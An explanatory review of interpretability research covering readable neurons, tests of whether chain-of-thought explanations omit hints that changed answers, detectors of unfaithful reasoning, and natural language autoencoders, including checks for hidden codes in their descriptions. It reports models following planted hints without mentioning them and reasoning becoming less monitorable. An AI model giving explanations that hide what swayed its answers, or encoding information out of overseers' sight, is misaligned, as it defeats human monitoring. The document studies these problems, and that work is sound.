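*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues on the same team, describes a broader move away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. The team now tries to solve problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, choosing those where it has an advantage over other researchers. It measures its progress on proxy tasks that stand in for the real problems. Nanda had earlier led the work on modular addition, which produced one of the most complete explanations of any network.

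Anthropic's team followed a year later. For most of its history, it mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at different levels of abstraction.

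One reason is that people may soon learn less from what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that Claude and other systems have behaved badly in real incidents, and people need to find out why.

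These are good reasons for a safety team to change its plans, but they aren't evidence that complete explanations are impossible. Anthropic would have the same urgent problems if full reverse-engineering were possible but slow. DeepMind's results with sparse autoencoders are more relevant, although they concern only one tool and measure its usefulness. A linear probe, for example, can flag harmful requests very well without explaining how the model responds to them.

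### The case for readable neurons

While both teams were lowering their ambitions, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, was becoming more optimistic. Cammarata had earlier helped develop methods for studying single neurons at OpenAI. In October 2026, Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* drew wide attention by claiming that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. If neurons are readable as they are, researchers don't need sparse autoencoders or transcoders to untangle them.

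Much of the early evidence for tangled neurons came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed unrelated. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article about the essay.

In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

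The retraining experiment is stronger evidence than these reinterpretations because it changed the network, not just its description. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version of the same size, on the same data, with ordinary improvements to the architecture, and found that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were. If a shortage of neurons had forced the network to mix unrelated concepts, this change should not have helped so much. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

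For language models, Cammarata gives a rough estimate from Qwen3-32B, an open model. The estimate counts "poles" instead of neurons, because a neuron in this kind of model can push the residual stream in two opposite directions. Its activation is

activation = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

where *x* is the input to the MLP block, and *g* and *u* are two patterns that the neuron has learned. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative. The neuron multiplies its activation by an output vector *w* and adds the result to the stream, so it can add *w* in one context and subtract it in another.

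Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of these poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Earlier estimates were far lower. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable that year. The earlier studies used different models and standards, so the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent doesn't reliably measure progress.

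Cammarata's standard depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this spread to related patterns recursive generalization, and argues that it explains most of the neurons that appear to have unrelated jobs. Someone who saw only the finished neuron could reasonably count two jobs. Cammarata acknowledges this problem, notes that the percentages also depend on how many weak activations one includes, and presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

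### Measurements from November 2026

Two studies soon tested parts of this view more systematically. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the essay with Cammarata among its authors, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token.

Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of those neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent, so most of the computation seems to depend on a small number of strong activations. If the original loss were 2, that increase would lower the probability of the right token by about 6 percent on average. Because this is an average, the model might do as well as before on easy text but fail at a few tokens where the answer depends on careful reasoning.

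Tigges and colleagues then traced what activates each neuron and how later parts of the model use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others, but some did have several unrelated roles. Tracing a neuron's effects is a better test of this than checking whether the texts that activate it look alike, because texts that look unrelated can have the same effect on the model.

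AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The predictions were right 95 percent of the time when the alternatives were random text. Random text is an easy comparison, because a description such as "the *Titanic*" is enough to separate passages about the ship from recipes and football reports. It is harder to predict whether the neuron also fires for other ships. False alarms are a further problem for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the model wrongly predicts that it will fire in 5 percent of the others, there would be about 50 false alarms for every real case.

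In a more demanding test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The result is good evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses, because the test measured how well they restored the model's behaviour rather than how plausible they sounded.

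The second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. It looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the Gospel writer John. Its inputs alone suggest two unrelated functions, but in both cases it adds the token "John" to the output. An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention "John".

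Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off to test how the model recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact. An explanation of one answer might therefore have to list many neurons, even if each one can be interpreted.

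This partly answers Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that almost no neuron responded best to a specific two-word phrase. Individual neurons could clearly represent broad concepts even if only combinations of neurons identify a particular phrase. But researchers would then have to explain the combinations. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that how much these combinations matter is an open question.

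In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire texts, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the techniques work on closed models with unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to carry over. Size alone does not seem to be the obstacle, since Cammarata reports similar results for open models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

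### What the critics dispute

Some researchers greeted Cammarata's essay as a historic advance, but others were much less impressed, *Media Monitor* reports. Potts said that it amounted to little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on formal explanations of neural networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far.

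The two November studies, which came after these replies, weaken the charge that the idea is only a hunch. They do less to answer Potts's other objection. Readable neurons are a better starting point than unreadable ones, but researchers still have to work out how thousands of them, together with the attention heads, produce an answer.

Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent could both be roughly right, because they may describe different things. Cammarata counts the neurons for which a person can identify a function. Hilton's figure, as reported, has no unit or counting method, so it is better to treat it as an expert's judgement than as a measurement. It makes most sense as an estimate of how much of a model's behaviour anyone can explain from its internals. We can know that a neuron adds "John" when it fires without knowing why the model named John instead of Luke as the author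 of a passage, which depends on many other neurons and on the information that attention moved to that position.

The replacement model has readable features but often fails to match the original model, which suggests how hard it is to explain a whole model from its parts. Descriptions of single neurons may run into the same difficulty. Tigges and colleagues measured how well a description could replace one neuron. A more direct test of Cammarata's optimism would replace many neurons with their descriptions at once and check whether the model still gives the same answers.

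## Experiments in which the true cause of an answer is known

When researchers trace how an ordinary language model reached an answer, they usually have no known correct explanation to check their account against. One way around this is to add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, such as a claim that a particular wrong option is correct, and then see whether the model's explanation mentions it.

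Researchers run every question with and without the addition to the prompt to confirm that it affects the answer. Suppose a model chooses option C for 80 percent of questions when the prompt recommends C, and for 20 percent when it doesn't. The recommendation then raises the rate by 60 percentage points. The 80 percent figure alone would overstate the effect, because the model sometimes chooses C without the recommendation. If the recommendation changes an answer and the model's explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out a known cause.

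### Hints that models follow without mentioning

In an early experiment of this kind, described by Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts with multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. Their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and instead contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

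Chen and colleagues (2025) put a hint stating an answer in the prompts of models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Many researchers nevertheless treat such reasoning as a record of how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and about 22 percent relied on this assumption for their methods or safety claims. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

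Hint tests become less informative as models improve, because better models ignore the hint more often, which leaves researchers nothing to look for in the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call this a vanishing signal. They cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

A model that resists hints may still leave much of its reasoning unwritten. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its written reasoning omits key factors.

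### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests overstate unfaithfulness. A chain of thought compresses a large, distributed computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. In their view, a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete but accurate in what it does describe.

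They first reproduced the usual result in three small open models. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, or black squares marking the suggested option. When the hint changed the answer, at least 80 percent of the chains of thought did not mention it, for every model, dataset and type of hint. In two larger models, the figure was as low as 65 percent on one dataset.

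Zaman and Srivastava then checked whether the chains that omitted the hint affected the answer at all. In one test, taken from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), they replaced the whole chain with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in 60 percent in one of them. The earlier paper had found that models relied heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others.

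They also measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the written reasoning. Let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = *p*(hint, original reasoning) − *p*(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = *p*(no hint, hinted reasoning) − *p*(no hint, original reasoning)

The "hinted reasoning" is what the model wrote when it saw the hint. Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 10 percent. If the probability rises to 30 percent when the hint is added but the original reasoning is kept, the direct effect is 20 points. If it rises from 10 to 40 percent when the model is given the hinted reasoning without the hint, the indirect effect is 30 points. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. With the metadata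 hint, most of the effect was usually direct.

This is good evidence that the written reasoning often helps to produce the answer, but that doesn't make it a faithful explanation. The professor's opinion may lead the model to write an argument for C, which may then lead it to answer C. A reader who sees only the argument won't learn that the model would have argued for something else without the professor's opinion. Similarly, the derivation built backwards from a hint concealed where its cosine came from. An explanation can't include every small detail, but a complete one must include critical causes, such as a hint that changes the answer.

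Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models are more likely to mention the hint if they get more chances. They sampled 128 chains of thought per question and estimated the probability that at least one in a group of 16 would mention it. For the professor's opinion, this probability reached almost 90 percent in gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 50 percent in the other two small models. For the metadata and black-squares hints, extra samples made little difference in the small models.

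The rise is weak evidence, because sampling more chains makes at least one mention more likely even if mentions are rare and random. If each chain has a 10 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 mentions it is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 percent. A user normally sees only one chain. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions should produce similar growth for every kind of hint, but the mention rate for a hint that models almost never mention would stay near zero whether or not mentions are random.

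The measurements are also unreliable because they depend on another language model's judgment of whether each chain mentioned the hint. Only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 percent of the real ones. Missed mentions make the models look less faithful than they are, and false ones could inflate the results of repeated sampling. Zaman and Srivastava reached the same conclusion when they repeated the three-dots test on chains that contained no words from the hint. This supports their claim that the reasoning affects the answer, but not their claim about repeated sampling.

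### Predicting what the model will do next

The prediction test that Mayne and colleagues used needs no planted hints. It scores explanations by how much they improve another model's predictions about slightly altered questions:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If a predictor is right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 percent. The altered questions mostly came from real records and differed from the original in at most two details. For example, after a model judged whether a patient has heart disease, the predictor might have to predict the model's judgment for a similar patient of a different age.

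The gain was about 43 percent for questions about diabetes but 6 percent for moral dilemmas. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of 78 percent, but the explanations gave 36 percent.

Most of this benefit does not depend on a model describing its own computation. When the explanation came from a model of another family that had given the same answer, the gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 models, and from 35.0 to 33.2 percent for the Gemma 3 models. Across the five families, explanations from other families' models provided between 88 and 95 percent of the benefit of a model's own. Two models may answer for the same reason, in which case the other model's explanation is also correct, but it still produces most of the gain in prediction without access to the model being explained.

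*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar test in which both people and language models made the predictions, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too. These findings are compatible with the hint experiments. The questions contained no misleading hint and gave models no clear reason to misreport. The gain is also an average, so an explanation could be a good guide to a model's usual behaviour but omit what swayed it in an unusual case.

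### A false expert opinion

Readers can't tell from an explanation's wording whether the model used a cause that the explanation leaves out, so Eftekharizadeh designed an experiment to examine the computation that produced the explanation.

The experiment used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Before each question came the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option. The model answered, and a second prompt then asked why it had chosen X. Paired runs without the sentence measured how much the expert's opinion affected the answers:

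| Model | Rise in choosing the expert's wrong option | Explanations that cited the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | at most 1.8% |

Eftekharizadeh read every explanation that an automatic detector had flagged, then ran broader searches for mentions it had missed. These searches found only eight among 8,464 explanations. A 48-token limit had cut off seven of these just before they named the expert. Longer explanations might have cited the expert more often, but the rates would have to rise enormously to match the effect on the answers.

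Qwen3-8B was able to cite the expert, but did so less often when it had followed the expert's opinion (3.1 percent of cases) than when it had resisted it (16.7 percent). The other models did not show this pattern strongly, and Eftekharizadeh does not explain it.

### Three kinds of internal evidence

To look for the expert's influence on the explanation, Eftekharizadeh compared prompts that differed only in which wrong option the expert recommended. The model had to explain the same answer in each. If the explanation depends on the recommendation, changing the recommendation's internal representation should shift the model's next-word probabilities towards what they would be if the expert had named the other option.

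A shift alone is not enough, because many changes to a network affect its output for reasons unrelated to the expert. Each intervention therefore needs a control that resembles it but carries no information about which option the expert named:

specific effect = effect of the intervention − effect of the control

The first kind of evidence is attribution, in which a researcher disables or patches parts of the network one at a time to find a small group that accounts for most of an effect. Because some parts matter for writing any fluent text, the researcher compares this group with a random group of the same kinds of parts from the same layers. In an earlier trial with a different hint, the best 24 of 476 parts recovered 91 percent of the hint's effect on the answer, almost three times as much as a matched random group. For the explanation, the best group at first did 2.4 times as well as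 a random one, but in a separate check it did only 1.85 times as well. That was below the required factor of 2, and the effect was also too small compared with its variation.

In the second kind, transport, the researcher copies activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation. This moved the explanation's probabilities by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the expert's recommendation. As a control, copying activations from a run in which the expert had recommended a different option moved them by 0.189. Activations from almost any other run seem to have this effect, so the shift is not evidence that the copied activations carried the expert's opinion into the explanation. An early version of the test also deleted the expert's sentence from one of the runs, which misaligned the tokens between runs and produced a separate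 misleading effect.

The third kind of evidence is recoverability, which means finding a direction in the activations from which the expert's recommendation can be read. Eftekharizadeh treated each activation as a sum:

activation = effect of the question + effect of the option the expert named + noise

Subtracting two runs of the same question removes the question's effect and leaves the difference between two options. A least-squares fit to many such differences estimates the effect of every option. The direction for a change from A to B is the estimate for B minus the estimate for A, so it can be calculated even if few questions included that exact change. On new questions, these directions accounted for 94 to 97 percent of the variation in the differences for the first three models.

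To test whether the explanation used the fitted direction, Eftekharizadeh edited the activation at the last token of the prompt that asked for the answer. One edit erased the part of the activation along that direction, and the other replaced that part with its value from a run in which the expert had named a different option. The model can access this position through attention when it generates the explanation later in the text. Eftekharizadeh used only this method on the final test questions, and had fixed all the rules for them in advance.

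### Why scrambled labels worked almost as well

In Qwen3-1.7B, the edits had no detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the recommendation had a statistically detectable effect, but it was only about 0.01% as large as the effect of changing the expert's sentence itself.

The largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, where erasing the fitted direction produced 0.28 percent of the natural effect. This was tiny, but reliably larger than the effect of erasing a random direction chosen to resemble the model's typical activations.

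In a second control, Eftekharizadeh applied the same fitting procedure to the same activations but scrambled the labels, so that a difference between A and C might be labeled F and B. Erasing the resulting direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, but the rule fixed in advance required reliably less than half. The two edits were about the same size, so a larger edit cannot explain why the control reproduced so much of the effect.

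The scrambled direction may have worked because it still combines real differences between runs in which the expert recommended different options. It therefore probably lies in the part of activation space that changes whenever the recommendation changes, and erasing it could disturb the explanation without removing any particular recommendation. A random direction is less likely to lie there, which would explain why it was an easier control to beat.

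If this is right, the scrambled direction is still partly related to the expert's sentence. Failing the control is then evidence against the claim that the explanation used the specific option the expert named, but the sentence may still have had a more general influence. Scrambling also changes which pairs of options the fit connects, so Eftekharizadeh calls the comparison a strong stress test but says it doesn't perfectly isolate the recommendation.

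### One ambiguous pass

Eftekharizadeh tested Llama-3.2-1B after the others, and it met the criterion in one of the two tests. Replacing the recommendation had 0.047 percent of the natural effect, reliably more than either control in all three repetitions. Erasing the direction had no detectable effect on the test questions, although it had appeared to work on an earlier set.

The pass is ambiguous because the edits differed in size, and a larger edit could have a larger effect whatever it represents. Every direction had the same length, but a direction's length does not determine how much an edit along it changes an activation. The edit to the expert's recommendation was about three times as large as the scrambled control's and twelve times as large as the random one's.

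The comparison also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model had to explain, because that answer was X and the expert named either X or another option. The explanation might be sensitive to agreement but not to the particular option. Eftekharizadeh kept the pass on record because the result met the criterion, and reported both problems beside it.

The failed tests leave open whether the expert influenced the other models' explanations. Each final test changed only one direction at one position. The expert's sentence was still in the prompt, so attention heads could read it directly while the model wrote its explanation. The information could also be stored nonlinearly or spread over several positions. A convincing negative result would have to rule out these possibilities.

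The same applies to the near-perfect readability of the recommendation. Llama-3.2-1B followed the expert less than half as often as Llama-3.2-3B, but the recommendation was almost equally readable in both. It was most readable in very early layers, close to where the words entered the network, as one would expect whether or not the model later used the information.

### Checking written reasoning against internal traces

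In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell correct reasoning steps from incorrect ones using the internal computation of the model that wrote them, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They made an attribution graph for each step and trained the classifier on numbers summarising each graph, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.

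The table gives the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50 percent. The alternative methods used the model's output probabilities or simpler measurements of its activations.

| Task | Graph-based classifier | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5% | 76.5% |
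| School maths problems | 70.2% | 62.6% |

The improvement is clear, but the classifier would raise many false alarms. When set to catch 95 percent of the wrong steps, it also flagged 37 percent of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80 percent in the school problems. After training on arithmetic, it scored 57 percent on the school problems, below the best alternative. Zhao and colleagues also say the method takes too much computation for everyday use.

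The researchers used a graph to repair one mistake. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied the result by 7 too early. The researchers found an unusually active feature associated with multiplication and set it to zero. The model then added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147. This is better evidence about the cause of the error than the classifier's score, but it is a single example, and they ran it on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks.

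The classifier also tests whether a step is correct, not whether it is faithful, so it should flag a mistake even if the model wrote down exactly what it did.

In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to detect unfaithful reasoning directly. For each sentence of a chain of thought, their program selects a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. It traces a small circuit for those tokens and compresses it into a vector. It makes a second vector by averaging the model's activations over the whole sentence. The program then builds two graphs of the sentences, one from each set of vectors, and measures the distance between them, on the theory that unfaithful reasoning should produce a larger distance.

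The detector was right for 69 to 78 percent of the chains on four datasets covering logic, general facts, mathematics and biology, compared with 53 to 74 percent for a language model that judged only the text. Selecting tokens used about half the memory of Zhao and colleagues' method, which ran out of memory on two of the datasets. Detectors generally did poorly when they were trained on mathematics and tested on other subjects, or the other way round.

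These accuracy figures depend on human labels of whether each chain looked like a rationalisation or contained a broken line of reasoning. Nobody had planted a cause, so the labels may be wrong in the cases that matter most, where unfaithful reasoning looks convincing. Training also adjusted the distance to match these labels, so a large distance might reflect features of the text that annotators disliked, and a reader can't learn from it what the model left out. Running the detector on answers changed by a known hint would be a more direct test.

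In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) try to make this kind of warning easier to interpret. Their method tracks which words the activations promote at each layer as the model writes each token, similar to the readings of "Texas" and "Austin" in the Dallas prompt. A classifier then uses these traces to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful.

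### Looking for the concepts an explanation names

In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025) start from a model's explanation and look for its contents in the model. For example, they ask the model which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. The answer is Sweden, and the intermediate step is Ingmar Bergman. After the model answers and explains itself, a second language model extracts the intermediate step from the explanation. The researchers then use a tool that turns activations into words to search for that name in the activations from which the model computed its answer. If they find it, they count the explanation as faithful.

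When Gemma-2-27B answered correctly, 69 percent of its explanations passed, compared with 48 percent for the 2-billion-parameter version. A true explanation can fail if the tool misses the name. A false explanation can also pass, because a name can be present in the activations without contributing to the answer. Even when the four tested models were right, the correct intermediate step was readable in only 48 to 65 percent of cases, so the models may often have used a shortcut.

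Bhan and colleagues used a stronger test on explanations that models gave when classifying news articles and legal documents. They removed a concept named in the explanation from the model's activations and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. When Gemma-2-9B answered correctly, an average of 96 percent of the concepts in its explanations passed for news articles, but only 56 percent did for legal documents. The test covers only concepts that the researchers had listed in advance and could detect with a linear probe. It can show that a named concept had no effect, but an explanation can score 100 percent and still omit the main cause, as most explanations in the expert experiment did.

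Bhan and colleagues also trained probes to recognise explanations that their method had marked as unfaithful. The probes scored between 61 and 75 percent on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 100 percent is perfect. Steering the models along the direction these probes had found turned 8 to 11 percent of the unfaithful explanations of two-step answers into ones that passed the method's test. One explanation changed from naming the linguist Morris Halle to naming Noam Chomsky, whose name was readable in the activations. Steering may have led the model to report a step it had used, or it may have made the model name whatever was easiest to read from the activations. Removing "Chomsky" from the original computation and checking whether the answer changed would help to distinguish these possibilities.

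## Translating internal activations into sentences

Bhan and colleagues checked whether a model's explanation named the right film director by using an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to take an activation as input and describe it in words. People can read these descriptions without knowing how to interpret features or attribution graphs. But a description can be fluent even if the activation doesn't contain what it describes.

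### Training models to read activations

Patchscopes, an early method, needs no training. It copies an activation from one run of a model into a second run, where the model answers a question about the activation or completes a sentence such as "The name of the city is" (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*). If the activation represents Dallas, the model should write "Dallas".

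Pan and colleagues instead trained a verbalizer on LatentQA, a set of activations paired with questions and answers. They knew the right answers because the text each activation came from contained them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a pair, from a conversation in which the user asked for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the answer is that it presents such paradoxes.

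Karvonen and colleagues call models of this kind activation oracles. They added more kinds of training data, including classification tasks and a task in which the oracle receives an activation and must reproduce up to 50 of the tokens before it. Huang and colleagues used a similar task to train predictive concept decoders, which also answer questions. A decoder first passes the activation through a layer of learned concepts, only a few of which can be active at once, so its answer can depend only on those concepts.

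All these trained verbalizers need examples for which researchers already know what the activation contains. A question can also prompt a made-up answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it confidently gave an irrelevant reason about making a brand name memorable. Simple rewordings of a question changed their oracles' scores by up to 10 percent.

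*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that when an oracle had to predict whether a model was about to answer A or B, it scored only 0.55, where guessing scores 0.5. When the model had to solve arithmetic problems without writing out its reasoning, the oracle made up answers regardless of the problem.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026. An NLA does not need questions or known answers. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study:

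activation *h* → verbalizer → text → reconstructor → rebuilt activation *ĥ*

The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description of an activation, which is inserted in place of one word's vector. The reconstructor receives only the resulting text. It consists of the original model's layers up to the one that *h* came from, followed by a linear step that produces *ĥ*. For the Claude models in the main tests, that layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network.

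Training begins with a warm start, because an untrained copy has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. For a text that stopped at "in the Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote that the name "Joseon" had to be completed and that the text was a formal historical chronicle. The verbalizer learned to write such summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries were guesses about what a model might represent.

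The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation *h*, and the reconstructor uses each one to produce a rebuilt activation *ĥ*. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small error, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The reconstructor learns to reduce this error at the same time. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the warm start.

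The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing *h̄* scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.6 and the NLA's error is 0.18, the score is 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

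NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Changing a rhyme by editing the description

In the circuit-tracing study, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a line about a carrot and planned its "rabbit" rhyme in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same line, and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break also mentioned a rabbit.

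To test this, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

edit direction = rebuilt activation (edited text) − rebuilt activation (original text)

When they added enough of this direction at the line break, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 at the layer where the earlier study had located the planning.

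The edit is evidence that "rabbit" in the description corresponded to something that affected the rhyme. However, the reconstructor might turn any text that repeatedly mentions mice into a direction that makes the model write "mouse". A second experiment avoided this problem by using an edit that did not mention the new answer. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers would be rewarded, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a direction that made odd numbers much more common.

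Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the edited state is causally connected to the model's choice, but they object to calling it a belief because a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs could respond to steering in the same way. The experiment is also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it does not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

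A successful edit supports only the part of the description that was edited. The descriptions of the couplet also referred to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which was not in the prompt.

### Looking for a hidden code

The reconstruction objective does not require readable text. In early experiments without a warm start, some NLAs drifted into garbled text while their reconstruction improved. The text could also read normally but carry information in its word choice or order that only the reconstructor can interpret.

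Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained a hidden code by rewriting them before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training. Shortening the descriptions or removing their contradictions caused a larger reduction, but these changes also removed information. The researchers concluded that there was little evidence of a hidden code.

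A code can survive paraphrasing if it consists of false statements. Suppose a verbalizer writes "mirror" whenever the text mentions a lamp, and the reconstructor learns to map "mirror" to "lamp". A French translation would use "miroir", and the reconstructor could still recover the lamp.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes of this kind in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where every fact was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer made false statements that the reconstruction depended on. When a separately trained reconstructor read the same descriptions, the share of statements about the coded facts that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. True statements still helped, so the second reconstructor was not simply worse. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's NLAs use such codes, but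 the paraphrasing tests are weak evidence that they don't.

### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

People can check an NLA's claims about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract these claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions and judge them against the text. About 64 percent of claims about themes were supported, compared with 28 percent of those about named people or things and 24 percent of those about specific details, such as quotations.

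The false claims were usually related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's output included the claim that the text mentioned *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real source that the passage did not name. Specific, fluent but false statements like this are called confabulations.

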